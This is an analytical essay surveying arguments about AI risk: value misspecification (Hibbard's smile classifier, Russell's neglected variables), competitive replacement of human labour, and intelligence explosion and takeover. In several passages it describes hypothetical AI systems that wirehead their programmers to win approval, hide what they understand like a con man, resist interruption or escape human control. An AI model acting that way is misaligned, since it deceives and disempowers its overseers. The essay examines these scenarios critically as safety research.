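The most useful part of the exchange is Yudkowsky's message of 12 June, which distinguishes telling two things apart from classifying them as someone wants. Any machine can tell a smiling woman from a molecular smiley face, because the images differ. The difficulty is deciding which belongs in the category "good", and the images alone cannot settle that. Yudkowsky imagined a first set of fifteen training examples, with three human smiles marked as good and twelve dogs, cats, boats and cars marked as bad. The rules "a smiling person" and "anything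 shaped like a smile" both fit all fifteen. The machine is then given a second set of eighteen items, including two human smiles and three tiny smiley faces. The first rule accepts only the two human smiles, while the second also accepts the three smiley faces. A more intelligent machine would still not learn which rule its trainers had in mind unless it was already trying to find out.

Hibbard answered on 15 June that people agree very widely about what counts as human, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn this consensus if it were rewarded for agreeing with people's classifications. This is a better reply than his remarks about stupidity, because he explained where the missing information would come from. But Yudkowsky had already objected that a machine rewarded for hearing people agree might make tiny molecular speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" Hibbard needed a way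 to reward real agreement from real people without also rewarding imitations of it. Neither man explained how to do this or proved it impossible.

Neither Hibbard nor Yudkowsky changed his position much afterwards. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to reason, because Yudkowsky's hypothetical machine could control the galaxy but not recognise a face. Yudkowsky retold the dispute in *Magical Categories* (2008), pointing out that Hibbard's proposal had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal and was not a straw man. In 2011 he added that excluding every artificial smile would not be enough, because the machine would then produce as many smiling human faces as the available matter allowed. This separate objection concerns the goal itself. A machine could identify smiles perfectly and still be dangerous, because smiles are only a small part of what people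 want.

In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), Hibbard still held that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity is intelligent enough to learn human values. Muehlhauser largely agreed, but replied that being able to learn human values does not motivate a machine to act on them.

### Ten hours in a workshop

Even a machine that correctly recognises everything in its goal can cause harm through how it treats what the goal leaves out. Russell wrote in November 2014 that a system optimising a function of *n* variables, when its objective depends on only *k* of them, will often "set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that if we care about one of those variables, the solution may be very bad.

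Imagine a workshop that has 10 hours a day to divide between production, *p*, and maintenance, *m*. The owner's planning program scores only production:

p + m = 10

score = p

Every hour that the program moves from maintenance to production adds a point and subtracts none, so it moves them all and ends with p = 10 and m = 0. Maintenance falls to zero only because it competes with production for the same hours and earns no points. If maintenance had its own staff and budget, the program could maximize its score without cutting it, which is why Russell wrote "often" and not "always".

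How much the owner loses depends on what the owner wants. If maintenance only keeps the place tidy, the true value of a day might be p + 4√m, where the square root makes each extra hour of tidying help less than the last. The best plan is then 6 hours of production and 4 of maintenance, worth 6 + 8 = 14. The program's plan is worth 10, so the owner loses less than a third. But if the machines break down without maintenance, the true value might be p × m. The best plan is then 5 hours of each, worth 25, and the program's plan is worth nothing.

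The program has the same faulty score in both workshops, so it makes the same extreme plan. Russell's observation explains why an optimiser neglects what its score leaves out, but fragility also requires that the things people care about behave like the second workshop, where losing one spoils the others. Some probably do. Good health, for instance, is worth much less to a prisoner. A crude repair can also recover a lot of value. If the owner requires at least 2 hours of maintenance, the program will do exactly 2, and the day in the second workshop is worth 16 instead of nothing.

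Carmakers have run into milder versions of the problem. In Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), the roboticist Dorsa Sadigh describes self-driving cars in San Francisco that stall in the street to avoid a plastic bag blowing in the wind. Cars designed to be extremely safe drive slowly and brake so often that passengers feel sick. As the argument predicts, the programmers' lists of preferences were repeatedly incomplete, but the cars did little damage, so the programmers could extend the lists after each complaint.

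Russell concluded that nobody should try to write out a full list of human values. He replied to a critic in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* that no one he knew in alignment believed in a single universal set of values to put into a machine.

### The nanny and the dopamine drip

Loosemore (2014) developed Hibbard's complaint into a general attack in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. The title refers to a machine that is told to make people happy and puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a chemical in the brain's reward system. Loosemore thought such a machine was logically incoherent.

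Loosemore argued that a machine able to overpower humanity would have to know a great deal, including that its concepts are vague, its probabilities may be wrong, and it has to cut its searches short. If its programmers told it that the drip was plainly not what they meant and that a design error must have led it to the plan, it could carry on only by treating its own conclusions as beyond question. Loosemore called this assumption the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. It contradicts the machine's knowledge that it is fallible, and he expected a machine with this contradiction in its design to notice it and redesign itself to be safe.

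Rob Bensinger of MIRI had replied to an earlier version of the objection in 2013, with the slogan that the genie knows but doesn't care. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) reprints the central passage. In his argument, the programmers write the goals of a first, "seed" version of the machine when nobody understands human values well. Their imperfect code still causes the machine's behavior even after it has become clever enough to know exactly what they meant. They cannot fix this by telling the seed to adopt better values once it is wise enough, because they would have to code that instruction too, and the seed does not already know what they mean by "better". They also cannot ask the finished superintelligence for help with the seed, because the superintelligence does not exist yet.

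Bensinger's reply defeats the main part of Loosemore's argument. Loosemore treats the drip plan as a mistaken conclusion that a rational machine would correct once somebody pointed it out. But the machine may have made no mistake about any fact. It can agree that its programmers wanted something else and built it badly, and still have the goal they gave it. MIRI's research agenda compares this to people who understand that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to children, but still use contraception.

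Loosemore's argument about checking was stronger. Yudkowsky had considered code that makes a machine try to satisfy its programmers, and objected that the machine might rewire their brains so that they approved. Loosemore asked why a machine that has to check with its programmers before it acts would rewire them before checking. A machine built to maximise approval may well score highest by rewiring its programmers, but one that must ask before it does anything would break that rule if it rewired them without asking. Yudkowsky's bad result therefore depends on the design, and Loosemore was right to object when people described it as almost unavoidable.

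He also argued that his opponents had assumed one kind of design, in which a logical core pursues an explicit goal. He preferred systems that satisfy many weak constraints at once, so that no single badly written goal decides everything. He noted that no machine of the logical kind had come near human ability, while the other kind included about seven billion people. Modern neural networks are closer to the design he preferred than to the one he criticized. But many of the people he counted as examples understand what others want and ignore it.

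### The dispute over language models

Critics drew a simpler objection from machine learning. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel pointed out that engineers already train systems to do things nobody can specify precisely, such as recognising faces and flying helicopters, and asked why human preferences should be different. The objection does not dispute that human values are complex, but it makes their complexity less alarming, because people do not have to write millions of digits by hand if a machine can learn values from examples.

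In 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model that could discuss ethics sensibly and usually did what people meant. Many people took this as a refutation of Yudkowsky, and MIRI's researchers answered that they had never expected an advanced AI to misunderstand human values. Barnett accepted their answer but thought it overlooked the second of three possibilities. A machine may understand what people value without telling them what it knows, as a con man understands his victim. It may also give people a usable statement of those values, by telling them openly and reliably how good or bad any outcome is. Or it may care about the values and act on them. Barnett agreed that MIRI had always expected AI to understand human values and had always thought it would be difficult to make AI care about them. He argued that MIRI had also thought it would be hard to get a usable statement of them, and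 that GPT-4 was well on the way to providing one.

Barnett had good evidence from MIRI's own publications. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he said of the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse plays the sorcerer's apprentice, that "as fictional depictions of AI go, this is pretty realistic". The first difficulty he named was that Mickey's instructions left out other things Mickey cared about. Yudkowsky had listed the complexity of value among five theses from which he inferred that making AI friendly would take a lot of extra work. Barnett also noticed that Bensinger's genie cares a great deal about the goal in its code but ignores what its programmers intended, so on Bensinger's account too the trouble starts with a badly stated goal.

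Soares remembered the argument differently. He recalled people saying that of course an AI could read Wikipedia, observe some humans and work out what they value, but that "the hard bit is in making it care". He had long held that most of the problem lay in getting a powerful mind to pursue any chosen target, rather than in choosing the target. Yudkowsky added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. According to reviewers of Barnett's essay, he denied there that the story was a parable about AI and said that it concerned only how much information human values contain. One reviewer found the denial implausible. It is at least consistent with the story, since the Outcome Pump has no mind and could not misunderstand anybody, but it does not really answer Barnett's point that people can now get much of that information by asking a machine.

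Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 does before it could match people at science in general. This is probably the most important admission in the dispute. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised a remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. If that had been true, machines would have become able to explain human values only when they were nearly powerful enough to take over, too late for the explanations to be used. One reviewer described the change similarly, saying that people used to think only a superintelligence could extract human values into a convenient form, and that it would kill us.

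Barnett seems right that one part of the problem has turned out easier than the early writers expected, but it is less clear how much this helps. His evidence is that GPT-4 judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person, and he argues that the story of the burning building requires only this, since it is about the judgements "you would make". But people make those judgements about outcomes they can imagine. A powerful optimiser would search through a vast number of strange outcomes for the one with the highest score, and might find one that the model rates highly by mistake, as Hibbard's machine found the molecular smiley faces. A million sensible conversations may not reveal which rule a model has learned, just as fifteen correct answers did not reveal which rule Hibbard's machine had learned.

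A year later Barnett restated the argument in terms of behaviour. He recalled that around 2015 many people expected a general AI to follow its assigned goal rigidly and to a destructive extreme. Language models, he wrote, usually carry out instructions as the user meant them. This behaviour is stronger evidence than good answers to ethical questions, because it concerns what the models do. But the evidence comes mostly from ordinary requests, where the intended action is also the easiest to find. Long tasks that a model carries out alone are a better test, since they give it more chances to satisfy the wording of an instruction in a way that nobody wanted.

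Later work has also questioned whether a machine needs to have all human values. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that the goal should be AI that follows instructions safely, which leaves much more room for error. Such a system does not need an exact idea of a good future, because nobody is asking it to create one by itself. Above all, it needs a dependable motive to reject any plan that involves escaping human control. Specifying that motive takes much less than specifying everything people care about, but the system still has to care about it, and GPT-4's good understanding of human values is not evidence that it would.

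## Machines that replace people through competition

A machine that does exactly what its owner meant can still put people out of work. Several early writers thought that enough such machines could replace people entirely through competition, even if nobody had stated a goal badly.

Machines vary, and buyers prefer the more useful ones, so manufacturers copy and improve those and stop making the rest. People then arrange their work and their lives around the machines until they can't easily do without them. People mostly gain from this while they are the ones buying, operating and repairing the machines, but the trouble starts if machines take over those roles too. Suppose a haulage firm keeps its drivers out of loyalty when a driverless lorry costs half as much to run. It has to charge more than rivals that use driverless lorries, so it loses its customers to them. This can happen even if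 no rival dislikes drivers, because firms in this market can keep serving drivers' interests only while doing so is profitable.

### Butler on both sides

In his 1863 letter to The Press, Butler wrote that "subservience to the use of man" had done for machines what natural selection did for animals and plants. His example was the knob under the bowl of his tobacco pipe. It had once been a broad, flat foot that kept the hot bowl from marking the table, and it had shrunk through disuse. He thought such leftover parts were rarer in machines than in animals because people select faster than nature does.

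Samuel Butler expected machines to treat people kindly because they would need people to build, feed and repair them. But he added that machines would need people for their kind to survive only until they could reproduce by themselves, and that people were eager to help them do it. He then called for "war to the death" against every machine. He wrote that if readers thought this impossible, that proved their servitude had begun.

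Butler (1872) developed the argument in *Erewhon*, a novel about a country that has destroyed most of its machinery. Three chapters reproduce the treatise that persuaded its people to do so. In the first, *The Book of the Machines*, the treatise's imaginary author fears no existing machine, only "the extraordinary rapidity" with which machines are changing. He considers the objection that people remain the masters because they scrap any machine that stops being useful, and answers that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". He argues that if people lost every tool and all knowledge of how to make more, they would be extinct in six weeks. Steam power has allowed the population to grow, he says, so withdrawing it suddenly would bring anarchy. He also argues that anyone who neglects to improve his machines falls behind those who do.

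Other Erewhonians see no reason to worry as long as people remain "in any way profitable to the machines". They offer this as comfort, but it implies a danger, since people would suffer once they stopped being profitable. The treatise doesn't make this point. Its writer says he would lose all self-respect if he believed his descendants could be anything but human, and he wants to destroy three hundred years of mechanical improvements.

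It is hard to say how much of this Butler meant. In an 1872 preface he denied that he had been laughing at Darwin, and hinted that his target was the "specious misuse of analogy" in another book, which he did not name. He also wrote a reply, in which a second Erewhonian argues that machines are only detachable limbs, so that a spade lengthens the forearm and a train is a foot that five hundred people can share. Butler had already tried this view in another newspaper article and later built his own theory on it, so it was probably closer to his real opinion than the call for war. The argument is more convincing for a spade than for a machine that digs without anyone holding it.

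### What happens to wages

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, the economist Robin Hanson put the point about profitability into a mathematical model. He distinguished two effects of machines on workers. A computer that does an architect's calculations complements the architect, who can design more buildings, so an hour of the architect's time is worth more. A computer that designs the buildings substitutes for the architect. Machines have mostly complemented human labour so far, and wages have risen. In Hanson's model, the same steady progress could later make wages fall.

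Suppose a machine does a worker's job for 10 dollars an hour, and its cost halves every two years. An employer will not pay a person more than the machine costs, so after *t* years the highest wage at which the person can compete is:

wage = 10 × (1/2)^(t/2)

That is $5 after two years, $2.50 after four and about 31 cents after ten, even though the worker has not become any less skilled.

The example assumes that the machine does the job as well as the person, that manufacturers can supply as many machines as employers want, and that the worker has no better-paid job to move to. It also assumes that customers don't care who does the work and that no law protects the job. A person who does three times as much work per hour as the machine can charge 30 dollars an hour at the start, but only 7.50 dollars after four years.

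In Hanson's fuller version, computers first take the jobs in which people have the smallest advantage, and people keep the rest. Each job done well makes the other jobs more valuable, so wages rise with the economy while computers do only a few jobs. Later, wages depend on the cost of machine labour multiplied by people's advantage in the job computers are about to take. If computer prices halve every two years, that advantage must double in the same time to keep wages level. Wages can keep rising if there is always some job at which people are far enough ahead, or if customers will pay extra for a human, such as a waiter. If people's advantage has an upper limit, wages eventually fall almost as fast as computer prices.

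In one of Hanson's calculations, computers go from doing a quarter of all types of job to three quarters in four years. The economy booms because firms can add machine workers much faster than the human population grows. With figures that Hanson considered conservative, annual growth rises from 4.3% to 45%, and world output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. But the model also assumes that firms can build new machines instantly and that the machines never wear out, which makes the estimate less conservative than he suggested. No such boom had happened by 2025, when world output was still growing by roughly 3% a year.

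Falling wages need not make people poor. If people as a group keep a fixed share of the world's capital, their income from it grows with the economy, and Hanson thought it could rise rapidly. But someone who owns no capital has only a wage, which might fall below what a person needs to live on. The model also assumes that owners keep what they own, and whether they could do so when machines did nearly all the work is a political question.

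### Moravec's long retirement

In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) expected robots to take over farming and manufacturing, and later management, law and research. People could not live by selling services to one another, because the money they spent on food and goods would go to the robot industries and never come back. He proposed that voters tax the industries and pay everybody a pension, "gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth". Robots would not be able to vote. Engineers would build all of corporate law into the companies' software, much as Asimov built laws into his robots, including clauses that made law-abiding companies act together against any company that broke the law.

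This is a serious attempt at design, but Moravec also described how competition would weaken it. A community that taxed too heavily would drive its companies elsewhere. Companies would move their research into space, and when a parent firm failed, its divisions there would have no taxes to pay and no voters to supervise them. They would redesign themselves, and their inbuilt laws would matter less and less. Any that failed to keep up with its neighbours would probably be eaten, as would people who left Earth too late. "Darwinian selection will remain the final arbiter", he wrote. He hoped that decency would survive, because trustworthy beings find it easier to make deals. This gives powerful machines a fair reason to be honest with one another, but no reason to look after people who have nothing to trade.

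The prospect of machines replacing people does not seem to have troubled Hans Moravec much. His 1988 book, *Mind Children*, describes a world in which humanity's "own artificial progeny" have usurped it. In the extracts in *All quotes from Hans Moravec's Mind Children*, he explains that human culture still depends entirely on biological people, but that machines able to maintain and improve themselves could one day carry it on alone. Our DNA would then be "out of a job". In a passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* reprints, he argues that people have "very little choice" about building such machines, because a deadly virus or an asteroid will arrive sooner or later, and only a large, diverse and fast-growing culture can expect to survive. This argument persuades only a reader who cares more about the culture than about the people in it, because if machines replace everyone, there will be no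 people left to save from these disasters.

### A future with nobody in it

Moravec could regard the machines as descendants partly because he expected them to be conscious. In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Bostrom questioned whether competition would let them stay conscious. He imagined minds that run as software and can copy and edit themselves. To save money, they might replace parts of their own thinking with standard modules, one after another, until nothing conscious remained. The result could be a society more intricate than ours but with no beings whose welfare mattered. Or the minds might stay conscious but give up humour, love, games and art, because minds that did nothing but work would outcompete those that took time off.

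A small disadvantage in growth can leave one kind of mind far outnumbered. Suppose one kind spends everything it earns on copying itself and doubles its numbers every year, while another spends a little on music and friendship and grows by a factor of only 1.8 a year. If they start out equal, the first kind outnumbers the second by about 8 to 1 after 20 years and by nearly 200 to 1 after 50. The second kind is still growing, and it disappears only if space or energy runs out and the majority takes its share. Bostrom's worst case therefore requires scarcity as well as competition.

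Good had considered a similar future in 1970, in a passage quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, and was calmer about it. He wrote that if people died out and machines could not be conscious, the machines' society would continue in a complex and interesting way but would be pointless. He gave it a value of zero, which he thought was better than many human societies, in which most people had lived in misery while a few enjoyed luxury. Bostrom was comparing such a future with the good one people might have had instead, and by that standard a value of zero is an enormous loss.

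### Why one good machine is not enough

A team that states its machine's goal correctly avoids the danger of a badly stated goal, but its machine must still compete with others. The machine may cost more to run because it stops to consult people, or it may refuse profitable work that harms them. Other firms will then sell machines without these limits, and the team's machine can lose to them even if it works as intended and its goal never changes.

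The same pressure applies to governments. In a 1966 passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* also reprints, a writer named Cade predicted that nations would have to surrender control to "mechanical ministers" or be dominated by nations that already had. A government might therefore give up control even if its leader understood the danger.

Remedies for competition therefore have to apply to everybody. Butler's Erewhonians destroyed the machines of a whole country, and in 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy asked researchers to give up some technologies. Bostrom thought that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, could steer evolution for good. It might be a democratic world government, a very powerful machine or a moral code that everyone shared and enforced. So one well-designed machine could be enough if it became strong enough to set the rules for the rest.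 Hanson and Yudkowsky later argued about whether any one machine could become that much more powerful than the others.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Position* (2025), a conference paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues on what they call gradual disempowerment, revives Butler's argument about dependence. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well only because they needed people to take part. That reason disappears once machines are more competitive as workers, officials and even companions. Decision-makers who resist lose their places to others who don't. People may fail to coordinate against this even if they notice it, because the pressures in one part of society spread to the others.

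The main reply, in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, is that people will have time to respond to a slow problem as it develops. They will understand it much better once it has begun, and powerful AI can help them if it is not badly misaligned. Handing decisions to such AI might even increase people's effective control, since human leaders are often selfish and incompetent. This is a good answer to the claim that any transfer of decisions to machines is a loss, but it is weaker against Butler, who expected people to notice the problem and find that they could no longer do without their machines.

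Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the gradual scenarios for a different omission. They include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process, as if society would move towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička expects people to react to what they believe is coming, as depositors who expect a bank to fail rush to withdraw their money. The resulting conflict might stop or redirect the adoption of AI, or might itself do great damage.

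Some historical evidence supports this criticism. Moravec himself recalled that factories ruined millions of home workers, and that after difficult political changes labourers' hours fell by half. But those factories needed labourers, who could therefore strike. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy in which a strike would not stop production, and people who opposed the machines would have to rely on votes, property or force for as long as they had them.

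## Rapid self-improvement and the loss of time to correct mistakes

Replacing people through falling wages and a lengthening retirement would take years or decades, long enough for them to see what was going wrong and argue about it. The intelligence explosion Good described could happen much faster. If machines design better machines that design better ones in turn, a mistake in the first machine's goals may pass to far more capable successors before anyone finds it.

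### Good's argument, 1959 to 1965

Good (1959) described the explosion at the end of *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture to IBM mostly about perceptrons, an early kind of artificial neural network. He supposed that somebody had built a good enough machine for perhaps 100 million dollars. Its owners could then use it to design a better one. Machines would take over every problem of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. Whether this led to Utopia or to human extermination would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so he wanted them to have the aim of serving people.

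In the last paragraph of the lecture, Good thought that no mechanical brain would be much use until it was near a "critical size", so the world would go very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many. He recommended simulating intelligence on ordinary computers because this would "lengthen the transition period" and give people a chance to adapt. Von Neumann had used the phrase "critical size" ten years earlier, in lectures that *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes. He held that automata below a critical size could build only simpler automata, but above it the process could become "explosive". Neither man could estimate the critical size.

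In 1962 Good described a route to the explosion. Evolution took billions of years to produce a baby, but human forms appeared only in the last million. He inferred that the main problem was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would then cost many times more, and one with that of a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more again. People could educate this last machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

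The lizard argument relies on the time evolution took, which is a weak guide to what engineers would find difficult. Evolution took a very long time to produce flying animals, but engineers built aeroplanes long before they built a machine that could walk well. Good allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that it did not. In a note he wondered whether a brain above a certain size would become unmanageable, as businesses and countries can. An editor of the book added that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would make slow progress on them, and later critics based their case on this point.

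The version that most people quote is the one from 1965. With its steps numbered, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines can design better ones still, and human intelligence is soon "left far behind".

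The third step follows from the first two and gives us one round of improvement. If people designed the machine and it is a better designer than they are, it should be able to improve on their work, including itself. The fourth step needs more, because the second machine might be only slightly better than the first, and the third only slightly better than the second. Each redesign might also take longer than the last, or have to wait for a new factory. Good said only that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen.

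B. V. Bowden said on British television in August 1962 that nobody needs a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of merely human ability would be uneconomical, but replied that one costing twice as much could probably be ultraintelligent. He gave no calculation to support this. If he was right, machines would match people only briefly before surpassing them.

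Good was still hopeful when he wrote the 1965 paper, which begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He took an economist's estimate that John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain". He wrote that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

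Good seems to have become much less hopeful. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the film-maker James Barrat describes a note that Good wrote about himself in the third person when he received a computing award in 1998. Nobody read it out at the ceremony, and Barrat got a copy from Good's former assistant. In it Good attributes the opening sentence to the Cold War and "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction.'" He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and compared people to lemmings. The assistant remembered this as a change of mind about the intelligence explosion, but in the passage Barrat quotes, Good still expects very powerful machines and has only given up hope that people will stay in charge of them.

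### Why speed matters

Wiener's bottle manufacturer lost money at a steady rate until he corrected his target. A machine that has a bad target and is also improving can do more damage each month than it did the month before, and the people trying to correct it fall further behind.

Suppose a laboratory needs six months to discover a fault in a machine's goals, agree on what to do and repair it. If the machine's ability doubles every five years, it will be about 7% more capable by the end of that time, and what the staff learned about it in the first week will still be roughly true. If its ability doubles every month, it will be 64 times as capable, and the staff's early findings will be out of date.

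Rapid self-improvement also limits testing. The fault Yudkowsky saw in Hibbard's smile-recognising machine would not show until the machine could make molecular smiley faces. If the machine took ten years to become that powerful, people would have many chances to notice odd behaviour, but if it took a weekend, they would have to get the goal right using only evidence from the weak machine.

None of this follows if people can stop between one generation of machines and the next. In Good's 1962 version, people ask the machine for a new design, so they could also choose not to ask. The argument therefore needs a reason why nobody would pause. One could be competition between firms or governments, the reason Good gave in 1998. Another is that the machine might resist interruption.

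Vinge (1993) did not expect anyone to pause. *The Coming Technological Singularity* quoted Good's argument and called superhuman intelligence "the essence of the Singularity". Without it, Vinge thought, people would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He expected a sudden change, and argued for this by comparing people with animals. Animals adapt by natural selection over many generations, while people can imagine the results of an action before trying it, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected minds that could run such simulations much faster than we can to pull away from us as we had pulled away from the animals. He also complained that Good had not gone on to the worst consequence, that such a machine would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits.

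The comparison makes a faster pace believable, but it does not show how much faster. A person can imagine a hundred bridges in an afternoon and still has to wait for the concrete to set when building one. Vinge himself wrote that if nobody automated the design of software and hardware, computers would become very powerful and then stop improving.

### Chalmers's reconstruction

David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, put the argument into a form that other philosophers could attack. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) he used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument is:

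1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers added "absent defeaters" to every line of his argument, to cover anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others. He also defined "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades. A reader can accept the whole argument and still expect people to have thirty years to correct a mistake, so it supports Good's conclusion about how intelligent machines will become better than it supports the worry that people will have too little time.

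Chalmers defended the second premise by arguing that people will probably create AI by an extendible method, meaning one they can improve to get more intelligent results. Writing programs and training machines both look extendible. Having children, Bowden's "usual method", does not, which is why it has never led to an intelligence explosion. Copying a human brain exactly in software might not be extendible either, at least at first, because someone could do it without understanding how the brain works.

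The third premise rests on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He explained how it could fail. A 10% gain in one generation might produce only a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine would then be better than the one before, as Good said, but the total improvement would never exceed about 21% (1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … ≈ 1.21). If every generation gained 10%, the machines would be more than ten times as capable after 25 generations.

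Chalmers allowed for other obstacles. Intelligence may have an upper limit. The ability to design machines may have little to do with the other abilities people care about, so machines could become very good at improving their own code but remain ordinary at everything else. War or a shortage of materials might interrupt progress. He took most seriously the possibility that people or machines could continue but would choose not to.

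The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published more than twenty replies in 2012. In one of the more useful ones, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter distinguished thinking faster from thinking better. If a whole society of simulated minds ran a thousand times faster, its members would notice nothing, because everything around them would speed up too. People outside would see a flood of results they could hardly follow. Greater speed alone may therefore cause trouble for anyone supervising the machines, even if no machine ever has a thought that a person could not have had.

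Hanson replied that Chalmers was right but had told us little. He argued that anyone who extends past trends would expect enormously greater mental capacity within a few centuries, and that older generations have always come into conflict with more capable younger ones. This seems a fair reply to Chalmers's conclusion, which he stated in terms of centuries and decades. It doesn't answer Good, who expected the change to be too sudden for people to adapt as older generations usually have.

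### When growth explodes

A simple equation brings out what the disagreement is about. Let *I* stand for the ability of the best machine, and let its rate of improvement depend on that ability:

dI/dt = c × I^k

The constant *c* sets the initial pace, and *k* determines how strongly greater ability speeds up further improvement. If *I* = 1 at the start and *c* = 0.1 a year, improvement begins at 10% a year whatever the value of *k*.

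| Years | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |

With *k* = 0.5, each doubling takes longer than the last, about 8 years for the first and 12 for the second. With *k* = 1, growth is exponential, like compound interest, and every doubling takes about 7 years. With *k* = 2, the first doubling takes 5 years, the next 2.5, and the next 1.25, so infinitely many doublings would fit into 10 years. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the equation must stop being true before year 10. It describes a process that keeps speeding up until something outside the equation, such as a shortage of energy or chips, stops it.

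Any value of *k* above 1 eventually gives an infinite result, though it may take a long time. With *k* = 1.1, the machine reaches 2.87 after ten years, only slightly more than the 2.72 of ordinary exponential growth, and the result becomes infinite only after a hundred years. Someone who measured the first ten years with a small error could not tell which curve the machine was following.

Growth can also be dangerous when *k* is low. With *k* = 0.5 and *c* raised from 0.1 to 2, ability quadruples in the first year. A committee that meets once a quarter might not keep up with that growth, even though it isn't an explosion in the mathematical sense.

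Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes what determines *k*. He wrote that intelligence increases at a rate equal to optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the machine does all the design work itself, the effort grows in proportion to *I*, so constant recalcitrance gives *k* = 1. If recalcitrance rises with the square root of *I*, because the easy improvements are gone, *k* is 0.5. If each improvement makes the next one proportionately easier, *k* is 2. Bostrom also expected a crossover, the point at which the machine starts to contribute more of the effort than people do. Before the crossover, progress depends largely on how many engineers the project can hire, so slow progress then would not rule out fast progress afterwards.

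Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) frames the question as one of returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra thinking you gain by using thinking to build better minds. He looked for evidence in the history of the human brain. It is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and natural selection did not become more effective while producing it, yet only people build cities. He inferred that returns on better minds had not been falling sharply, at least over that range. But people also owe their cities to knowledge accumulated and passed on over thousands of years, and a human who grew up alone would not do much better than a chimpanzee. Yudkowsky did not claim to have settled the question, and asked people on every side to write down the return curves they assumed so that others could test them against history.

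All these curves share the problem that *I* has no natural unit. In chess, for example, a player rated 200 points higher than their opponent will score about three quarters of the points in a match, whether the players are beginners or masters. A program that gains 100 rating points a year is improving linearly by that measure, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Since the same record can look steady or exponential, one has to ask what the improvement lets the machine do.

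### One machine or many firms

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on their shared blog, *Overcoming Bias*, in late 2008. Both thought that very rapid growth was possible. Hanson noted that farming and then industry had each multiplied the growth rate of the world economy many times as they spread, and he estimated that another such change would make the economy double every week to every month. He expected a large part of the world to grow together, while Yudkowsky expected one project, perhaps a small one, to leave everyone else behind.

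Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which claims to have found a set of tools that improve one another. It plans to sell nothing for years, using its tools only to make better tools, and then to take over one industry after another. Hanson asked whether his readers would invest. Few would, and he thought they should be equally doubtful about a lone AI project. His historical example was Douglas Engelbart, who set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. The team demonstrated the mouse and hypertext in 1968 and changed computing, but it did not outgrow the rest of the industry. Others took up its ideas and improved them.

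Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had not changed his team's brains, whereas a program that rewrites its own code improves the thing doing the improving, which no firm has ever done. He also thought a few changes to a mind's basic design could make a great difference, as they seem to have done between chimpanzees and people. Hanson thought a mind's ability depends mostly on a huge stock of detailed knowledge, which no single insight can supply and which firms can buy from one another.

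If a rival copies everything the leader does six months late, and both grow by 10% a year, the leader stays about 5% ahead. If both instead follow the equation's curve with *k* = 2, the leader has 10 to the rival's 6.7 at the end of year 9. Five weeks before the end of year 10, the leader has 100 and the rival has about 17. So a six-month delay that would hardly matter in an ordinary industry could be decisive in an explosive one. Hanson's case depends on growth being less explosive than this, or on advances spreading faster as their value increases.

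The difference affects whether mistakes can be corrected. Among many machines of similar ability, competitors and customers can expose one with a bad goal or refuse to deal with it. If one machine is far ahead, nobody can correct it.

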